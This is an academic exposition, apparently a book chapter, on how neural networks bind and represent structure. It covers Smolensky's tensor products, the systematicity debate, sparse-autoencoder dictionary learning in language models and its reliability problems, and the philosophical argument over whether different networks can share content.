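The most exact proposal came from Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. It starts from the definition of superposition given earlier. If Ψ(p) is the activation vector for a proposition p, then

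Ψ(p₁ and p₂ and … and pₖ) = Ψ(p₁) + Ψ(p₂) + … + Ψ(pₖ).

Addition suits "and" because the order of the terms makes no difference in either case. For the same reason, adding a vector for John to a vector for Mary loses the information about who loves whom. Smolensky therefore divides a structure into roles, such as agent and patient, and the fillers that occupy them. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. The vector that binds them is their tensor product, which for two vectors is the outer product frᵀ. The network has a binding unit for every pair of a filler unit and a role unit, and its activation is the product of theirs. The whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

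S = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₖrₖᵀ.

This example leaves out the verb and represents John as (1, 1), Mary as (1, −1), the agent role as (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role as (0.8, −0.6). For "John loves Mary", binding John to the agent role gives a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8), and binding Mary to the patient role gives one with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Adding the two matrices gives the first line of the table. Multiplying S by a role's vector, which Smolensky calls unbinding, shows who fills that role.

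| Sentence | Activations of the four binding units | S times the agent vector | S times the patient vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4) | (1, 1), John | (1, −1), Mary |
| Mary loves John | (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −1.4) | (1, −1), Mary | (1, 1), John |

Every binding unit helps represent both people, yet each person can be recovered exactly. The arithmetic is the same as in the rose-and-steak network, but the table is now a pattern of activity that disappears when the next sentence arrives, rather than a set of weights that lasts from one input to the next.

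Recovery is exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular. If the patient role is (1, 0) instead, its dot product with the agent role is 0.6, and the binding units for "John loves Mary" become (1.6, 0.8) and (−0.4, 0.8). Multiplying them by the agent vector now gives (1.6, 0.4), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. Smolensky calls this intrusion, and it is the same interference that occurs in a linear associator.

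Multiplying by (0, 1.25), whose dot product is 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role, still recovers John's vector, (1, 1), exactly. Such unbinding vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. A third role, for the verb, would break this condition because at most two vectors can be linearly independent in two dimensions.

Using more roles than dimensions makes recall less accurate but doesn't cause a sudden failure. For random role vectors of length one in N dimensions, Smolensky calculates an average intrusion of about

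√(2/(π(N − 1))).

With 100 dimensions the average intrusion is 0.08, so about 13 bindings can be stored before the intrusions, ignoring their signs, add up to the size of the right answer. With 10,000 dimensions about 126 can be stored. Smolensky notes that this estimate is pessimistic, since intrusions of opposite sign partly cancel. If the fillers are made of plus and minus ones, the typical net error in each entry of a retrieved filler is 0.35 with 13 bindings in 100 dimensions.

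The larger problem is the number of units required. Binding fillers with 100 entries to roles with 10 takes 1,000 units. In "Sue thinks that John loves Mary", the filler of one role is itself a structure, so the number of units is multiplied by 10 again. Two levels of structure take 10,000 units, and four take a million. Later researchers developed methods that compress the product back into the original number of dimensions, but these recover the fillers only approximately.

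The choice of roles also matters. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network in effect defined each sound's role by its two neighbours. This suits English, where the past-tense ending depends on the verb's last sound, not on how far that sound is from the beginning. But these roles cannot distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa", because the sounds in both have the same set of neighbours.

Adding the vectors for two sentences also creates an ambiguity that no choice of binding vectors removes. The sum for "John loves Mary" and "Sue loves Tom" is the same as the sum for "John loves Tom" and "Sue loves Mary". To keep the two sentences apart, the network has to bind each sentence's vector to its own role before adding them.

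### Whether recoverable constituents do any work

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, argued that tensor products do not meet the challenge. They hold that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does (quoted in Aydede, *Language of Thought*). When the network represents "John loves Mary", its binding units are active, but the vector for John need not occur anywhere. They conclude that Smolensky's vectors represent constituent structure but do not have it, and that the constituents cannot cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to them.

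The example above casts doubt on this inference. Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 from the last two binding units and zero from the first two. Its input is 1 for "John loves Mary" and "John loves John", and −1 for "Mary loves John". The unit's input therefore depends on the agent and not on the patient, although no unit or group of units is reserved for the agent. Later processing can depend on this unit, and therefore on the agent as a constituent.

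Smolensky's comparison of local and distributed schemes generalizes the point. If the role vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), two binding units would represent only the agent and the other two only the patient, which is a concatenative scheme. The role vectors in the table differ from these only by a change of axes, so, as with the rotated local code, later units that compute weighted sums can give the same results in both networks. John's explicit presence in one network then makes no difference to what it computes, although the two networks differ in how they respond to damage and in what they can easily learn.

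Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that the binding units cause everything the network does and that the constituents are only a way of describing those units. But voltages cause everything a computer does, and nobody concludes that its symbols have no causal role. A better version of the objection is that one can split the numbers in the table into sums in endless ways, as with the combined weights for the rose and the steak. Smolensky's mathematics can show that a split is possible, but we need an experiment to find out whether a given network uses it.

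Smolensky defended the approach by distinguishing two levels of description. A mental representation is a pattern of activity at the lower level and a symbolic structure at the higher level. The lower level determines how processing runs, while the symbolic structure helps explain what the processing achieves. Smolensky did not want networks that merely implemented symbolic programs, which he thought would be as brittle as the originals. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, criticized the use of symbolic trees that explain how thoughts combine but cause nothing.

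Smolensky may concede too much in his reply. If changing a constituent predictably changes the network's behaviour, the constituent has a causal role in the ordinary experimental sense, whatever level one assigns it to.

David Chalmers offered early evidence in 1990. He used Pollack's method to compress sentences into vectors, then trained a second network to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for its passive version without first unpacking the sentence. The network also transformed sentences it had not been trained on. Aydede considers this generalisation too good to be an accident, but leaves open whether such networks could support all the inferences that systematic thought requires. Niklasson and van Gelder likewise wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that it was generally unclear whether the models of the time met the challenge.

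Aydede also argues that a network that met it would still have a language of thought, because Fodor and Pylyshyn had defined one by its combinatorial structure and by processes sensitive to that structure. Neither condition requires concatenation. This seems right as a reading of the definition, and it makes the question of who would have won much less interesting, since the distributed system would have constituents either way.

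### Fitting tensor products to recurrent networks

Smolensky designed his representations by hand. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky asked whether recurrent networks learn similar ones through training. Their networks read a sequence of digits, compressed it into one vector, and produced an output sequence from that vector. The researchers proposed a set of roles, such as each digit's position from the left. They then fitted vectors for the fillers and roles so that the sum of the bindings, after a linear transformation, came as close as possible to the network's vector. Finally, they tested whether the network's decoder still produced the right output when given the fitted vector.

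With suitable roles, the fits were very good. This is a substantial finding because an additive description has to account for a million six-digit sequences with only 60 vectors, one for each pairing of one of ten digits with one of six positions. The result did not extend to four networks trained on natural sentences, where a sum of word vectors without any roles approximated the representations nearly as well as the more elaborate schemes did.

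In 2020, Paul Soulos, McCoy, Linzen and Smolensky tested the constituents of a vector separately, which replacing the whole vector with a close approximation doesn't do. They studied a network that translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained a second network to find roles that fitted the first network's vectors, rather than choosing the roles themselves. They then subtracted the binding for one word from a command's vector and added the binding for another word in the same role. The translated actions changed as the analysis predicted.

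This experiment is the strongest evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's causal objection. The constituents existed only as terms in a sum spread over the hidden units, and replacing one of them changed the corresponding part of the output. The result is also more than a redescription of the network, because the researchers used the same fitted vectors to predict the effects of changes in different commands.

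This does not show that the network was systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who designed the command task, had reported in 2018 that recurrent networks translated almost all new commands correctly when commands were split randomly between training and testing. When training included many complex commands for other verbs but "jump" only on its own, the networks failed on nearly all commands such as "jump twice". A network can therefore use constituents for words it has seen in many combinations but fail to do so for a new word. In 2023 Lake and Baroni largely overcame this kind of failure by training a transformer on a stream of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. The ability to treat new words systematically therefore depends on training as well as on the form of the representation.

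### Binding in transformers

A transformer does not have to compress a sentence into one vector, because it keeps a vector for every token. That gives it more ways to represent relations. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey the possibilities, beginning with one that represents the ordered pair (x, y) as

Ax + By,

where A and B are two fixed matrices. Swapping x and y generally changes the result, and the pair takes no more dimensions than either member. The proposal is closely related to Smolensky's. For a fixed role, binding a filler and then applying a linear transformation amounts to multiplying the filler by a matrix, so the sums fitted to recurrent networks have this form too. Attention layers do something similar when they multiply information from another position by a matrix and add it to the residual stream.

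This kind of binding could mislead researchers who search for features. Suppose a layer multiplies the previous token's vector by a matrix A and adds the result to the current token's vector. A feature with direction v then also appears in the direction Av, and an unsupervised search is likely to list the two as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. In their hypothetical example, v represents toxic content, and a researcher who trains a toxicity detector on a harmless final word might find only Av, which records that the previous word was toxic. Subtracting Av would leave v unchanged at other positions, so the direction that best predicts toxic output may be a poor choice for preventing it.

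Echo features are analogous to Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John-agent" and "John-patient." They look atomic in a list of features, but the matrix A supplies the missing relation by turning any feature of the current word into the matching feature of the previous one. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single matrix that pairs up many apparent duplicates. Finding one would be good evidence that the network has reusable constituents rather than a long list of unrelated features. Outer products could make the list far longer, because 1,000 features allow a million pairs, many of them too rare for a researcher to find.

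Addition without roles also seems common. Klindt and colleagues report that in a vision network, the vector for a pink ball minus the vector for a ball, plus the vector for an elephant, comes close to the vector for a pink elephant. If the sums were exact, a pink elephant with a ball would have the same vector as an elephant with a pink ball. Any information about which object is pink must lie in the part of the vector that the sum leaves out. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2022 study that found little sign that CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, used tensor products or related schemes to bind properties to objects.

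Language models can also relate words by comparing vectors at different positions. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found a linear transformation of the vectors in the language model BERT that makes the squared distance between two words approximate the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. This is possible if each step is perpendicular to the others, since two such steps of length 1 give a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2. The finding shows that the tree can be recovered from the vectors, but not that BERT uses it.

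When a text says where Alice and Bob each live, language models attach similar "ID" vectors to each name and the place that goes with it. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt provided causal evidence for this in 2023. When they altered these vectors, the models answered as if Alice and Bob had swapped homes. An ID vector has no meaning by itself and matters only for which other vector it resembles. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a search for meaningful directions could therefore miss such vectors.

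Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger found in 2025 that language models combine three methods to retrieve paired information. To answer "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and their favourite foods, a model can use the pair's position in the list. This becomes unreliable for pairs in the middle of long lists, so models also use the word "pie" to find the name paired with it, and follow a pointer directly to the answer. Interventions that made the methods favour different answers showed how much each one contributed in different parts of the list.

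These experiments confirm that changing how a network binds items can change its answers as predicted, but they address Fodor and McLaughlin's objection less directly than the experiment on recurrent networks. In a transformer, the words "Alice" and "Bob" each have a vector at their own position, so the representations of the two people sit side by side, much as in a concatenative scheme. The links between them are the distributed part. A transformer's representation of a sentence can therefore be concatenative across positions and functional within each vector, and a researcher who looks at only one position may miss the structure.

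## What dictionary learning finds in a network's activations

To test whether a network uses a direction, a researcher first needs a candidate direction. Elman took his candidates from principal components. Dictionary learning instead finds directions that can lie at any angle to one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of research back to Hinton's work on learned representations and Elman's sentence network.

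### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The input here is an activation vector x from the network under study, whose weights stay fixed throughout. The encoder takes the dot product of x with the incoming weights of each hidden unit, adds a bias, and replaces negative results with zero. This gives a list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, called the code. The decoder multiplies each number by a direction dᵢ of length one and adds the results to a constant b:

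x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise the average of

|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in the code, so most of its entries end up at zero. Raising λ makes the code sparser and the reconstruction worse. Newer TopK versions instead fix the number of active entries by keeping only the k largest. If nothing made the code sparse, a large enough hidden layer could copy its input, which would be uninformative.

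The earlier example, in which principal component analysis could not separate two features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), shows how the penalty helps. Suppose each feature is absent or present at strength 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The table gives the sum of the code for three dictionaries that all reconstruct every vector exactly.

| Features present | Activation vector | Dictionary of the two axes | Dictionary of the two features | The two features plus a direction for "both" |
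|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 2 | 1.79 |
| Average | | 1.2 | 1 | 0.95 |

When there are only two directions, training therefore places them along the real features rather than the axes. Adding a third direction for the combination of the two features improves the result further, even though the layer has no third feature.

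Researchers give the dictionary more features than the layer has dimensions, to allow for superposition. Many different codes can then produce the same activation vector, and only the assumption of sparsity narrows them down. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) avoided stronger algorithms for this problem, partly because those algorithms might recover features that the network has no means of reading. They used a sparse autoencoder instead, whose encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

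### From one layer to a commercial model

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion activation vectors and closely examined one with 4,096 features. They argued that the typical feature in this dictionary is interpretable, and that several features are specific causal units that match no neuron.

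They had also tried to build networks without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons still had mixed meanings, because these can lower prediction error. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If a single on-off neuron fires only for A, three possibilities remain when it is off, so the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, two possibilities always remain, and the error is ln 2, about 0.69. Mixed meanings can therefore arise without either superposition or a rotated local code.

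*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. In a sample of ten million tokens, 65% of the largest dictionary's features never fired, leaving about 12 million that did.

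One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in pictures, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Others responded to brain science, tourist attractions and errors in code. To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each label fitted the text that activated the feature, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The researchers chose these features because the meanings were straightforward, so the ratings do not show how well labels fit a typical feature.

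They also steered the model by fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value α. The procedure keeps the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct and adds it back afterwards, so the new activation vector is

x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ.

Amplifying a feature is the same intervention as adding a multiple of any other direction, and the dictionary only supplies the direction. When the team amplified the bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the subject. Manipulating features for deception and flattery also changed the model's output. The team warned against reading much into the existence of these features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

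### An argument from features to parts

These results suggest an argument that a network has working parts even though its neurons have mixed meanings:

1. A layer's activation vectors are sums of a few features that people can interpret.
2. Changing a feature changes the network's behaviour in a way that fits the interpretation.
3. Anything with an interpretable content and matching effects is a part of the network.

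Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. Later experiments have tested almost every part of the argument.

### What the features leave out

The reconstructions in Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, so they may miss up to 35%. Steering experiments cannot show whether this remainder matters, because they leave it unchanged.

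Good reconstruction is also poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

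When all 3,200 artificial features were equally common, the TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while another type of autoencoder recovered three. The vectors therefore contained enough information to identify the features, but most of the methods reconstructed the vectors in a different way. The task was probably easier than finding features in a real network, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another and features of language do not.

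### Splitting and absorption

A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Splitting alone barely weakens the argument, since a coarser and a finer feature can both be correct. A more serious problem is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to some of its own cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead.

This lowers the penalty on the code. Suppose a layer represents "begins with a" and "begins with ab" along perpendicular directions of length one. Every word that begins with "ab" also begins with "a", so its activation vector is the sum of the two directions. The penalty is 2 if the code uses a separate feature for each direction, but 1.41 if it uses a single feature that points halfway between them and leaves the "begins with a" feature off.

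*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports a case of this kind in dictionaries for an embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. The table shows how often three features responded to inputs with each beginning.

| Feature | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" in a dictionary of 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| "a" in a dictionary of 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
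| "ab" in a dictionary of 2,048 | 87% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

The obvious label for the second feature, "begins with a", would be wrong for most words that begin with "ab". Under that label, the feature fails Burnston's standard that a description of a part must hold for untested inputs.

Peng and colleagues reply that the problem is temporary. They prove that if a layer is built from sparse features that vary in strength and occur in every combination, no smaller dictionary can describe it exactly without sometimes using at least twice as many features at once. (The extra direction for "both" in the first table is not a counterexample, because those features had only one strength.) They also prove that, under suitable conditions, dictionaries recover more of the true features as they grow, starting with the most common, so general features lost through splitting should eventually return.

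In their experiments, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features were best at recovering every level of three hierarchies, such as places and biological species, and the feature for "a" came back. But the temporary loss did not occur when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest one. This splitting seems to have come mainly from the researchers' limit on how many features could be active. That would support the theory, and it would also be a reason not to read a single dictionary as an inventory of the network.

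### Different dictionaries for the same network

Training a dictionary starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only these weights and found that dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B had only 30% of their features in common. They concluded that a dictionary is a practically useful way to decompose activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

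Individual features vary a great deal around an average of this sort. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. Unstable features fire less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones when comparing their effects. Removing the stable features still damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. Many unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

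The unstable features pointed in different directions in each run but covered much the same region of activation space, so they were not noise either. If twenty features lie in one plane, for instance, many different sets of directions describe activity in the plane about equally well, and which set training finds depends on the starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, though they do not claim it explains every unstable feature.

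Peng and colleagues found that dictionary directions were more stable than people had expected from earlier results. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, whereas principal components shared at most 15% and usually about 1%.

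All of these studies count two directions as the same feature if their dot product is at least 0.7. Random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of one of Peng's models typically have a dot product of about 0.02, so the matches are not chance. But matched directions can be as much as 46° apart. At that angle, a step of length one along either direction moves the activation vector 0.7 along the other and 0.71 at right angles to it, so two matched features could have noticeably different effects when used for steering.

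Dictionaries also have more features in common when they are trained on more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted features as matching only if both their encoder and decoder directions matched. For one type of autoencoder, the share of matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The dictionaries trained on less data already reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so dictionaries that perform similarly can still contain different features.

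Independent runs of dictionary learning keep finding a core of common features, and in that sense these features belong to the network. The evidence doesn't support saying the same of the other features, so a researcher who wants to treat a feature as a part of the network should first check that it is in the core.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Dictionary learning can find interpretable features even in a network that has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the features still scored high on the usual test, in which one language model describes a feature from examples and another uses the description to predict when it fires. Even an untrained network gives different words different vectors, so some directions will sort the input in a way that people can describe. Reproducibility did distinguish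 the trained network from the random one, which had almost no stable features.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. In one version, training had to keep each direction close to its random starting point, with a dot product of at least 0.8 between the two. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, at identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, at editing one fact, such as which country a city is in, without disturbing others.

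The comparison is less damaging than those figures suggest. A direction with a dot product of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a learned component of 0.6, which leaves a lot of room for learning in thousands of dimensions. Dictionaries with fixed directions explained 58% of the variance rather than 85%, and their editing scores fell to about 0.6. They still matched ordinary dictionaries at identifying concepts, presumably because, among tens of thousands of features, some will fit any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. But it means that an interpretable description, even with a successful edit, is weak evidence that training has found the network's own features.

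### Concepts that need several directions

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B represents some concepts on curved shapes rather than along a line, with the days of the week around a loop and colours on a curved surface. Moving an activation vector along one of these shapes, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, smoothly changes the model's answers, so the shape itself affects the model's output.

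A dictionary could represent a circle with a few directions that span its plane, but the penalty is lower with more. If the directions are evenly spaced and the code is as small as exact reconstruction allows, the penalty for points on a circle of radius one averages 1.27 with four directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with sixteen. Each direction then covers its own stretch of the circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports small gains of this kind in experiments with a circle and points out that they may leave fewer directions for rarer features elsewhere, since the dictionary has a limited number.

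Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries often do something in between, with many partly redundant features covering one shape. They think this explains several of the method's failures. For example, different runs can divide the same circle in different places, and changing the activation vector along one feature's direction moves it off the circle. They propose searching for groups of features whose activity is strongly related, whether the features tend to occur together or to exclude one another. If they are right, the candidate for a part is often the group, and a dictionary that lists "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" separately has split a single variable into several features.

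### Whether features have the effects their labels predict

In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a test of how well different methods make a model work a given concept into its answers. Sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple alternatives, and written instructions did best. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that many of the autoencoders' features had the wrong labels. They relabelled features using the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. With labels from several of the sites, steering came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but written instructions remained better.

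They kept at most the 50 best pairs of feature and label from each site, so the result shows that some features have the predicted effects but is weak evidence about the average feature. Steering did worse than a written instruction, but this does not count against features as causes, because language models learn to follow instructions, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage.

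Dictionary features are more fairly compared with ordinary probes. A probe is a direction that a researcher fits to labelled examples of one concept. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reported in 2025 that classifiers built from dictionary features did not consistently beat probes. One would expect a model's own unit for a concept to identify it at least as well as a probe does, so this result is mild evidence against treating every feature as such a unit. Dictionaries still have the advantage of finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

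Steering is also limited as evidence about normal operation, because it can amplify a feature far beyond its usual range. Similarly, an engineer can force the arms of Watt's governor by hand to angles they never reach in use. Gerasimov's removal of stable features is more informative, because it takes away activity that was already there, and prediction gets worse. But it tests features in bulk, so it doesn't show whether each one has the effect its label suggests.

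### The strong feature hypothesis

A network could contain many interpretable directions without consisting entirely of them. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent many properties as directions, and the strong version is that they represent everything this way. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong version with the claim that every direction has one meaning that people can understand. If it is true, a large enough dictionary would describe the whole computation. Several interpretability researchers who use dictionaries themselves doubt this hypothesis.

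Their simplest objection is that concepts have no natural smallest size. A dictionary could have one feature for dogs or a separate feature for each of a hundred breeds. A layer that represents three colours and three shapes separately needs six directions, but a large dictionary might have an entry for each of the nine coloured shapes, just as it listed "both" in the first table. In the extreme case, it could have one entry for every input, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them.

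Another objection is that some useful variables have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count, and nobody could identify that count by looking at which inputs make it large. Labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead. A feature may look highly specific in those examples but only record whether a noun is singular or plural in a particular circuit.

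The deepest objection is that even a complete list of a network's explicit features would leave out its tacit representations, a distinction made by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through future moves, may favor one move over another because of how thousands of simulated continuations turned out, even if no component explicitly represents that reason. The implicit rule in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network is an older example.

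These arguments show that finding more features is not evidence for the strong hypothesis, because the weak hypothesis predicts the same discoveries. They do not show that the strong hypothesis is false of any particular model. The weak hypothesis is enough for someone looking for an example of a worrying representation, but certifying a model as safe by checking every feature requires the strong one.

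### Features, components and stored knowledge

A feature's activation is a varying quantity, like the angle of the governor's arms, and the dictionary does not contain the weights that set it or respond to it. Even a stable, interpretable feature with the right effects is therefore not yet a component with a task, so the third premise of the argument fails as it stands. The evidence supports the claim that networks have many identifiable intermediate variables. This makes it more likely that some groups of weights have identifiable tasks, which the strong thesis about integrated systems denies, but it does not identify which weights they are.

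Dictionary learning barely tests the PDP group's claim that many items share the same weights. A dictionary learns only from the activation vectors of one layer. Replacing every weight after that layer with a random number would ruin the model, but the same training would still produce the same dictionary. The weights before the layer shape its activations, but different weights can produce the same activations. In the rose-and-steak network, for instance, a dictionary could list the two sights as clean features without separating the weights they share. Transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse code, come closer to testing the claim because they approximate what the weights do.

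## Whether different networks can represent the same content

A dictionary lists directions in one network's activation space, and another network has a different space. When two networks learn the same task from different starting weights, their units usually play different roles, and the networks may also have different numbers of units. Whether a state of one network can have the same content as a state of the other depends on what gives a state its content. Philosophers of connectionism argued about this throughout the 1990s, and researchers now measure something closely related in large models.

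### Content as position in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a state is its position relative to other positions in activation space, a view called state-space semantics. In one example, a network learns to sort photographs of faces into four families. Faces from the same family produce hidden vectors that cluster around a typical point. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland identifies the content of each typical point with its distances from the other three, so the individual units need not stand for anything.

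This makes content holistic, because moving one point changes the distances that determine the content of all the others. Churchland accepts this holism. He thinks a concept portrays some part of the world, often inaccurately, and that a person's beliefs help determine which concept it is.

Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore attacked the view in 1992. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

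1. Two concepts are similar in content to the extent that they occupy similar positions in the same state space.
2. Two state spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings.
3. Different people, and different networks, rarely have all their dimensions in common.
4. Deciding whether two dimensions have the same meaning already requires an account of sameness of content.

If the premises are true, state-space semantics cannot explain how two people could share a concept, or even have similar ones, without assuming what it is meant to explain. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) illustrates the third premise with two people's concepts of Nebraska. One thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks, and the theory gives no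 rule for how much this affects the similarity of their concepts.

Churchland could say that a dimension gets its meaning from whatever in the world causes activity along it. Fodor and Lepore reply that the concept of a dog could then get its meaning from dogs in the same way, and its position in a space would no longer be needed.

### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell rejected the second premise in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998). They proposed comparing the distances between points and ignoring the axes. One gives both networks the same m inputs, records the hidden vector for each input, and calculates the m(m − 1)/2 distances between the vectors within each network. The correlation between the two lists of distances measures how similar the networks' representations are. They published a fuller version in 2000.

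The table applies the method to three colours in three invented networks. A and C have two hidden units, and B has three.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Orange | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.2) |
| Blue | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.5) |
| Distance from red to orange | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance from orange to blue | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
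| Distance from red to blue | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A and B have a correlation of 1, although they have different numbers of units. A and C have the same number of units and the same vector for red, but their correlation is −0.16. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging a network's points doesn't change the correlation.

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways to imitate species with different senses. Three of the codes used measurements of light at different wavelengths. The fourth used only a sample's serial number, which carried some information because the list ran through the colours in order.

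| Networks compared | Correlation between their distances |
|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Different codes based on light | Above 0.8 |
| Same code, between three and ten hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Light and serial numbers, in a second experiment | About 0.3 |

The method clearly works across networks of different sizes, so premise 2 is false if "the same space" means the same axes. The evidence that networks with different senses agree is weaker. Two of the three light codes were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The comparison with serial numbers is the harder test, and the second experiment found little agreement there. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, since the gap had been smaller in their first experiment.

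A high correlation can also come from the task itself. Suppose two networks each group samples of the five colours into five tight clusters of equal size, one per colour, and the distances between clusters vary by about a fifth around their average. Even if the two arrangements of clusters are unrelated, the correlation is about 0.83, because both networks place samples of one colour close together and samples of different colours far apart. Training requires the networks to separate the colours, so a correlation of this size is weak evidence that the same colours are also most alike in both networks.

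### Whether similarity presupposes identity

Fodor and Lepore answered that the method compares states of the machinery, and that similar machinery need not have similar content. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also has a dimension for being alive and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on every dimension they share, but they are hardly the same concept. This is a good objection to comparing only the shared dimensions. Comparing all the distances between concepts would detect the difference if the test included some animals, because the second person's concept of a rock would be unusually close to them.

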